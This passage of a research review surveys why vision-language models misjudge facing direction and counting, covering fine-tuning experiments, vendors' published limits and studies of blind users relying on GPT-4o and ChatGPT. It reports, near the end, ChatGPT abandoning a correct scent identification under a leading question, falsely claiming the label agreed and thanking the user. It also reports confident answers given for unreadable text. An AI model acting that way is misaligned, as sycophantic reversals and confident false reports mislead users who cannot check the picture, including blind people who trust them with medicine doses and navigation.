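The team lacked the resources to collect a full training set this way, so it ran a small test on counting. It fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the share that its instructions had produced. The score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 50.7%, so the counting examples added 3.7 points, or about 19 of the 507 questions. The gain is small, but the comparison separates the effect of the added content from the effect of more training, which few repair experiments do.

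### Words for facing direction

Kamath's audit covers terms for where an object is, such as "left of", but not terms for which way it faces, such as "facing left". It is reasonable to infer that people who omit the position also omit the direction.

*Getting it Right* (Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on improving image generators, provides the closest available count. In a sample of LAION captions, 0.27% contained "left" and 0.75% contained "right". In COCO the figures were 0.16% and 0.47%. Even if every one of these words described a facing direction, only about 1% of the LAION captions would contain such a description. The true share must be far lower, since "right" has many other uses. The count does not cover phrases such as "looking at the camera" or "seen from behind", so captions may distinguish front from back more often than left from right.

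Chatterjee and colleagues also had LLaVA-1.5 write new captions for about six million images, with a prompt that asked for spatial relations. "Left" appeared in about a quarter of the new captions, but people who checked a sample of almost 2,800 sentences found only two-thirds correct. Kamath and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 had sometimes made similar errors in LLaVA-1.5's own training data, writing "left of" for "right of". Training on machine-written captions can therefore expose a model to more spatial words but also lead it to learn some of them wrongly.

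Some evidence suggests that captions naming a viewpoint are scarcer than pictures showing it. *Paparazzi* (Voigt, Hombeck and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP to search the LAION-5B collection for a car seen from below. None of the top three results for the text query showed one, but a search with a picture of a car's underside found dozens. The paper then fine-tuned CLIP on rendered objects with labelled views and measured how far its ranking of viewpoints was from the correct one, where 0 is a perfect match. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the average distance only from 4.13 to 3.95. A version that also contrasted each view with others of the same scene, forcing CLIP to tell similar views apart, reduced it to 2.99.

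The pictures also show some views of objects more often than others. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation*, sorted 10,000 LAION images into front, side and back views and found mostly front views. But they used CLIP to sort them, and CLIP may have trouble telling these views apart. Hand labels are more reliable. In a hand-labeled set of 2,845 ImageNet photographs, the object faces fully or partly away from the camera in 12%, fully or partly toward it in 43%, and to one side in 45%. Backs are rare in this set, but objects facing left and right are both common, so a shortage of pictures can't explain why models confuse left with right.

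### Whose left?

Those hand labels come from *Is 'Right' Right?* by Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), who propose a different fault in the training data. They argue that captions do mention direction but mix two conventions, so that "facing left" sometimes means the viewer's left and sometimes the object's own. A model would then be trained on contradictory descriptions of similar pictures. They give examples from COCO and LAION but don't count how often this happens, so the size of the problem is unknown.

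To fix this, Jung and colleagues retrained models on data in which left and right always meant the viewer's left and right. They used 2,445 of the labelled photographs and eight directions: front, back, left, right and the four diagonals between them. For each photograph, LLaVA-1.5-13B turned the hand label into three questions with answers. One was about visible parts such as a tail, another about how such details reveal the direction, and the last about which way the object should turn to face the camera. The team fine-tuned the language model and the connector but left the image encoder unchanged.

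The team's test, EgoOrientBench, has 8,365 images. Almost half are renders, and many others are drawings or paintings. The table shows results for its 400 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each direction, which the team kept out of training.

| Model | Choose one of eight directions | Yes or no | Answer in its own words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 12.2% | 52.2% | 14.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after | 42.4% | 62.2% | 65.5% |
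| mPLUG-Owl2-7B, before | 14.2% | 54.4% | 19.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B, after | 34.5% | 67.1% | 41.5% |
| InternVL2-4B, before | 15.4% | 54.1% | 22.0% |
| InternVL2-4B, after | 18.7% | 58.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o, not retrained | 36.0% | 75.7% | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 50.0% | not given |

Before retraining, the three open models did little better than guessing. Afterwards, LLaVA-1.5 beat GPT-4o on two of the three tasks, though it had been trained on photographs from the same collection. Its score for choosing a direction over the whole test rose from 17.9% to 33.7%, still below GPT-4o's 41.1%. The scores for answers in the model's own words may be too high, because GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the label.

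LLaVA-1.5 learned to name the facing direction of many different objects in new photographs while its image encoder, CLIP, stayed unchanged. CLIP's output must therefore already contain a good deal of information about facing direction, though the language model may have had to work out the direction from separate clues, such as where the head and tail are.

The claim that mixed labels caused the original errors has much less support. The team didn't train a comparison model on the same photographs with mixed labels, so the gains could come simply from more training on the task. The errors also don't fit the explanation very well. Mixed conventions should lead a model to swap left and right, but both conventions label an object that faces the camera the same way. Yet LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 mostly answered "front" or "front right", whatever the picture showed.

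The effect also depended on the kind of question used in training. When LLaVA-1.5 trained only on questions about visible parts, or only on questions about revealing details, its score at choosing a direction was 18.3%, almost the same as before. Training only on questions about turning raised it to 30.0%. All three kinds use the viewer's left and right, so consistent labels weren't enough. The training data may not be fully consistent either. In one published item, a tractor facing right has to turn clockwise to face the camera, but in an example from the prompt used to generate such items, a car facing right turns counter-clockwise.

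Retraining did little harm to LLaVA-1.5's performance on other tests. Its POPE score rose from 82.0% to 88.4%, and its scores on three general tests changed only slightly. Its accuracy at telling which of two objects is on the left rose from 47.5% to 62.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The model still made errors on animals whose heads and bodies pointed in different directions.

### Learning direction from rendered objects

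Labelling images by hand is slow, but once the front of a 3D model has been marked, images rendered from it can be labelled automatically with the direction the object faces. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Orient Anything*, used this method to train a specialised vision network that outputs angles and doesn't use language. They selected 55,000 upright objects from a public 3D collection, had Gemini 1.5 Pro identify the front of each, and rendered every object from 40 random viewpoints, which produced about two million labelled images.

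Gemini's role in this is surprising because VLMs do badly at the task the network was meant to learn. On 300 hand-labelled objects, Gemini identified the front 44% of the time from a single view, 74% with several views side by side, and 86% when the software also ruled out symmetrical sides. GPT-4o scored 31%, 87% and 92% under the same three conditions. Both models can evidently recognise the front of an object but have difficulty judging direction from one picture.

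The network gives a probability for each of the 360 degrees around the object. If the correct angle is φ, training asks it to give each degree i a probability proportional to

exp(cos(i − φ) / σ²)

where σ controls how widely the probability spreads. Neighbouring angles therefore earn partial credit, and 359 degrees counts as close to 1 degree.

Wang and colleagues tested the network on 1,600 COCO photographs, using the same eight directions as Jung's team. Its largest version got 72.4% right, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4o and 32.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, although its training included no real photographs labeled with direction. The comparison isn't quite even, because the network received each object already cut out of its background and had only this task. But the result shows that a network can learn facing direction from labeled pictures and apply it to photographs.

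Labels weren't the only thing that mattered, as tests with a smaller version of the network show:

| What the researchers varied | Version | Directions correct in photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder at the start of training | CLIP | 49.3% |
| | MAE | 57.3% |
| | DINOv2 | 69.9% |
| Form of the answer | One number for the angle | 21.5% |
| | One of 360 separate classes | 66.9% |
| | Probabilities spread over nearby angles | 69.9% |

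With the same labels, a network that started from CLIP scored 20 points below one that started from DINOv2. This supports a limited form of the encoder explanation, that CLIP contains some information about direction but is a worse starting point for learning it. The form of the answer made an even larger difference. A researcher who had tried only single-number answers might have concluded that the encoder couldn't represent direction at all.

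A model that is given the direction an object faces can still get questions that depend on it wrong. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the network's estimates as text and asked 200 questions about photographs and generated pictures, each also in a mirrored version. GPT-4o's paired score rose from 32.5% to 51.5%. On questions about where one object is from another's point of view, it rose from 27.3% to 40.9%. Some of the remaining errors come from wrong estimates, but others probably come from mistakes in reasoning about perspective.

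### Removing a concept from training

The studies so far tested whether added training improves performance. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) instead removed a concept, such as the zebra, from the training that joins a vision network to a language model. Both parts had already learned the concept. The vision network could classify zebras, and the language model could identify a horse-like animal with black and white stripes as a zebra.

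For the main experiment, the team trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with an encoder that had learned only from images, because CLIP would already have been trained on captions about concepts such as zebras. They chose 15 concepts, including pizza, umbrella and violin, and trained three models, each with five of the concepts removed from its training data. To remove a concept, they deleted every example that named it and every image that CLIP rated as likely to show it. They then asked the models to describe about 100 new images of each concept.

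The models named the concepts missing from their training data in 21.5% of the images, while a model with the full training data named them in 87.3%. For a much smaller captioning model, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%. One of the LLaVA models described a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". It had used the stripes but had not learned to connect the animal with its name.

This is the strongest evidence in this section that a gap in paired training can cause a blind spot, because the researchers created the gap themselves. It is less certain that such a gap explains errors about direction. The researchers removed almost all zebra examples, whereas millions of captions mention left and right. Even a few examples can help, since the model detected toothbrushes much more often when the filter initially missed about 20 examples with the spelling "tooth brush". Rarity alone is therefore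 a poor explanation for trouble with "left". The word may be harder to learn because a dog and a car facing left look so different, or because training does not require a model to use it.

Gideoni and colleagues offer a broader explanation, that images and language organize concepts differently. A linear connector can translate every concept's image vector into its word vector only if, whenever a weighted sum of the image vectors is zero, the same weighted sum of the word vectors is also zero. The team found that this condition fails in practice. For instance, relations such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" hold much better in text models than in vision models. They argue that the mismatch comes from what pictures and words contain, so larger models won't remove it.

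This kind of mismatch doesn't prevent learning, since the model with full training data recognized most of the same concepts. The researchers also trained 37 LLaVA models with different encoders, and those whose encoders matched the language model more closely scored higher on MMVP, BlindTest and Vo and colleagues' altered pictures. But other people had fine-tuned 26 of the encoders, many for narrow tasks such as detecting watermarks, and this could have damaged both the match and general vision. There was almost no such correlation on two reasoning tests, which counts somewhat against this objection. The team acknowledges it hasn't shown that a better match would reduce the errors.

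### What a successful repair can prove

If added training improves a model's results on new photographs without changing its encoder, the encoder's output must already have contained usable information. Jung's experiment supports that conclusion for facing direction. The improvement doesn't show that missing or inconsistent captions caused the errors, because extra training also teaches the answer format and reduces the model's bias toward certain answers. Fine-tuning on DORI, for example, helped far more on DORI's own questions than on most other orientation tests, and the gaze study tested its fine-tuned network only on people who appeared in the training data.

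Changing one part of the system can also reduce errors caused by another, as when a language model learns to make up for a poor encoder. Mixture-of-Features improved MMVP scores without any new captions about the missing details. If changing either the encoder or the training data reduces the same kind of error, the improvement isn't enough to determine which one caused the errors.

Added training that fails to correct an error is no more conclusive. Qwen2.5-VL-7B didn't learn to distinguish 90-degree from 270-degree rotations when trained on 1,000 rotated photographs, but Wang's network would also have seemed to fail if the team had stopped after trying the first answer format.

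Removing or altering one part of the training data is a better way to find a cause. For facing direction, researchers could train three copies of the same model on Jung's 2,445 photographs: one with consistent labels, one with mixed labels, and one with equally long captions that never mention direction. If the copy with mixed labels did as badly as the copy with no direction labels, inconsistency would be a plausible cause. If it did nearly as well as the copy with consistent labels, practice would explain most of the gain.

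## Errors reported by makers and users

The experiments so far used questions that researchers wrote or selected. Errors also appear in ordinary use. The companies that make the models publish lists of known limits, and several studies have followed blind and low-vision people who use VLMs to find out what is around them.

### What the makers warn about

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish guides for developers who send images to their models. The guides have no dates, so the dates below are those of saved copies. OpenAI, Anthropic's *Vision* and Google's *Image understanding* warn about much the same things:

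| | OpenAI, October 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 | Google Cloud, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | May misinterpret rotated or upside-down text and images | Might make mistakes on rotated images | Might make mistakes on rotated images |
| Small or unclear images | Advises enlarging small text | Might make mistakes on low-quality images or those under 200 pixels | Might make mistakes on low-quality or extremely low-resolution images |
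| Position | Struggles with precise locations, such as those of chess pieces | Gives approximate locations, which developers should verify | Isn't precise at locating text or objects |
| Counting | May give approximate counts | May be imprecise, especially with many small objects | May give only approximate counts |

The warnings about position mostly concern exact locations. The best models in Kamath and colleagues' test made almost no mistakes on simpler questions, such as which of two household objects is on the left.

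None of the three lists mentions facing direction, objects in unexpected places or missing parts. Yet missing parts matter in inspection, the setting that motivates MissingBench-Verified. A developer who read all three lists would learn to turn a sideways photograph upright, but would not learn that a model may report a spout on a kettle that has none.

Anthropic has changed its warning about Claude's spatial reasoning. In its 2024 guide, from the time of Claude 3, Anthropic described this reasoning as "limited" and gave reading an analog clock and describing the exact positions of chess pieces as examples of difficult tasks. It still used this wording in October 2025, but by November 2026 it had dropped both examples and warned only that the locations Claude gives are approximate. Its warnings about rotation, small images and counting stayed almost the same over this period.

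Newer models may well be better at clocks and chessboards, but Anthropic gives no test results to explain the change, and OpenAI still uses the chess example. An unchanged warning does not prove that a weakness remains, since the company may not have revised it. However, RotBench found clear rotation errors in models as recent as GPT-5.

OpenAI's list of limits hardly changed between June and October 2026. In June, OpenAI's *Images and vision* also required pictures to be "clear enough for a human to understand", but by October they had to be clear enough for the model to analyze. The new wording is more accurate, because a picture can be clear to a person and still mislead a model.

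OpenAI gives ordinary ChatGPT users a similar list of warnings on a help page (copy from June 2026). Google's developer guide for Gemini (copy from July 2026) has no list of visual weaknesses, only tips such as checking that images are the right way up.

In an example from the *Claude Cookbook*, Anthropic's collection of sample code, Claude counted ten dogs in a photograph of nine. This suggests that counting errors aren't limited to large numbers of small objects, but it is only one picture, and the companies don't say how often any of these errors occur.

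Anthropic also tells users to review and verify Claude's interpretations of images. A sighted person can usually do this by looking at the picture, but a blind person can't.

### Two weeks of questions from blind and low-vision users

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on errors in daily life. They come from a diary study, run from October to December 2024, in which thirteen blind people and seven with low vision used an app called VisionPal for two weeks. The researchers built VisionPal to work like Seeing AI, a popular app that describes photographs, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model.

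Participants took a photograph, received a one-sentence description, and could then ask further questions and fill in a short survey. The study produced 551 diary entries. The researchers compared the descriptions and answers with the photographs, so their figures include errors that the participants never noticed.

Of the 550 descriptions, 505 contained no false statement. But the researchers deducted points only for things that the photograph didn't support, so a description that left out an important object could still get full marks. This result is therefore weak evidence of what the descriptions missed.

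The answers to further questions were much worse. Participants asked 626 questions, and the researchers set aside 77 that the photograph couldn't answer, for example because it was too blurred or didn't show the relevant part. These are the results for the other 549:

| Result | Questions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but with nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
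| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| The model declined to answer | 59 | 10.8% |
| The model ignored the question, or the service failed | 22 | 4.0% |

So 22.2% of the questions received an answer with false information. Among the 468 questions that the model actually answered, the share was 26.1%.

Many of these errors involved text. The model gave false information in response to 54 of 156 questions about text or graphics (34.6%), including wrong cooking times and medicine doses. Poor focus or small print may explain some of these errors, but the model often answered confidently even when the text was unreadable.

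The app also made the kinds of error that the earlier tests measure. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had any blue mold. The app answered that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see some, and the mistake could have led someone to eat spoiled food. When a participant asked how to change a printer cartridge, the app described braille markings that the printer didn't have.

Only 21 questions were about where something was. The paper gives an error rate of 31.8% for them, or about seven wrong answers, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 55%. One wrong answer was about the location of a button on a car stereo. Location was also among the goals that most often left participants dissatisfied. They rated 20% of those entries unsatisfactory.

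None of these categories covers facing direction alone, so the study doesn't measure how often GPT-4o got it wrong for these users. The study's overall error rates are also specific to one older model and 20 experienced users, who submitted between 5 and 62 entries each. The team told them not to make critical decisions based on the app alone, which may have kept some of the riskiest questions out of the study.

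The app was still a large improvement on older technology. In the team's earlier diary study, which used a captioning model without a language model, only 101 of 316 descriptions got full marks, though the scoring was somewhat different.

### False answers that users trusted

Participants generally trusted the app, with an average rating of 3.76 out of 5. Only 26 of the 446 completed surveys had one of the two lowest scores. Low scores usually came from people who had acted on the answer straight away or asked a sighted person. For instance, someone who got the wrong seat number on an aeroplane found out during boarding.

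There were 122 answers with false information, far more than the 26 low trust scores. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since one entry could contain several false answers, 105 entries had no completed survey, and a user could notice an error and still give a fair rating. Even so, the difference suggests that participants overlooked many of the errors, which is easy to do when a wrong dose, for example, sounds as plausible as the right one.

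Good descriptions may also make people less careful. One participant gradually stopped checking the app's answers after it had been right several times. This is risky if that trust comes mainly from descriptions, because the app's answers to specific questions were wrong much more often than its descriptions.

### Wrong directions from live video

*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) studied the video mode that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in December 2024. Six blind people and two with low vision used it in four situations that involved examining objects and five that involved finding or describing places. Two researchers accompanied each participant for safety and recorded the session.

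ChatGPT did well when the relevant object was in clear view and didn't move. It correctly read the cocoa content of three chocolate bars and told one participant how to tilt a label to reduce glare. It also directed a woman with some remaining sight toward a bright area, and she found the building's entrance there.

Its directions were mostly wrong or unclear. It told one blind woman that a staircase behind her led to the first floor, but the researchers' video analysis showed that there was no staircase. It told another participant, who was searching for an umbrella, that the umbrella was "inside your bed", but there was no bed in the room.

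Some errors matched what is usually true instead of what the camera showed. ChatGPT told a participant facing a wooden door that the elevator should be behind it. When she asked why, it replied that it had assumed this from typical building layouts. It also gave a typical figure of 150 to 170 calories per serving when asked about some juice cartons, though none of them listed more than 100. These answers resemble the expectation errors in the earlier tests, but ChatGPT's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached an answer. The calorie label may also have been out of view.

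Some difficulties were not visual. One participant had to ask 18 times whether ChatGPT could see the umbrella, because it didn't alert them when something came into view. It also failed to keep track of where people had already been, and told a participant who had turned around to turn around again.

Chang and colleagues report examples of errors but not the share of answers that were wrong, and a study of eight people in chosen situations couldn't provide a reliable rate for ordinary use. But the recordings show that such errors happened to people who were trying to find their way. Without the researchers there, the participants would have borne the risk.

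ChatGPT shows a warning against using the video mode for live navigation or for decisions that affect health or safety. But the warning disappeared quickly, and screen readers, which read a display aloud to blind people, couldn't access it.

### Checking an answer without seeing the picture

Blind people verify AI output by trying a tool in low-risk situations before relying on it, using their other senses, asking sighted people and comparing results across apps, according to the study *Misfitting With AI* (2024). *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that they also retake photographs from another angle or against a different background and look for contradictions.

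How well this works depends on the error. A person can feel that a kettle has no spout, but can't touch a distant sign or safely search for a staircase that may not exist. One participant in the diary study, a Paralympic athlete, used the app to check that her guide dog was still nearby while she ran on a treadmill, where she couldn't easily reach down and touch the dog.

Comparing apps exposes an error only if their answers differ. Some of Luo and colleagues' edited photographs misled every model they tested, so several apps could agree that a missing part is there. Apps may also run on the same model, and then their agreement is even weaker evidence that they are right.

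Asking the same model again can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In the video study, ChatGPT correctly identified the scent of two spray bottles as ruby grapefruit. When the participant asked whether it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus, ChatGPT changed its answer, claimed that the label said peppermint citrus and thanked her for catching the mistake. A neutral question, such as what the label says, would at least not have suggested a wrong answer.

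*It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an older study in which blind and low-vision people used a prototype object recognizer on common foods, such as cans and bags of chips, and identified only half of its errors, even after several attempts. The foods were often similar in shape and size, so touch may not have helped much. The prototype probably wasn't a VLM. A VLM's fluent explanations could make errors easier to notice by giving users more details to check, or harder to notice by sounding convincing.

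The way an app presents a picture may also affect how skeptical people are of AI errors. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes earlier work on ImageExplorer, which lets people explore the parts of an image by touch. Blind participants who used it became more skeptical than those who read captions.

### How to count errors that users don't notice

Complaints and interviews will undercount errors if users catch only some of them. They will also misrepresent which errors are common, because users soon notice a wrong seat number but may never learn about an object the app didn't mention.

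Measuring whether people complete a task avoids part of this problem. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) reports a test in which 13 blind and low-vision people each used LifeInsight, a prototype for answering questions about everyday surroundings, in six prepared situations. They succeeded in 63 of 78 attempts (81%). Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues say LifeInsight used GPT-4V. But an attempt can fail for reasons other than the model's vision, such as a badly aimed camera, and can succeed despite a wrong answer.

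A better method is to record real questions and have sighted people check every answer, as the diary study did. *Say It My Way* (2026) provides more material for this. It studied how blind people adapt to their needs Be My AI, another popular app that describes photographs. Its 11 participants produced 55 interactions in the laboratory and 363 in daily life, and the researchers published 408 of them with notes on what each user wanted to know. Sighted reviewers could use these records to count misses, false reports and wrong directions, and could test newer models on the same photographs and questions.
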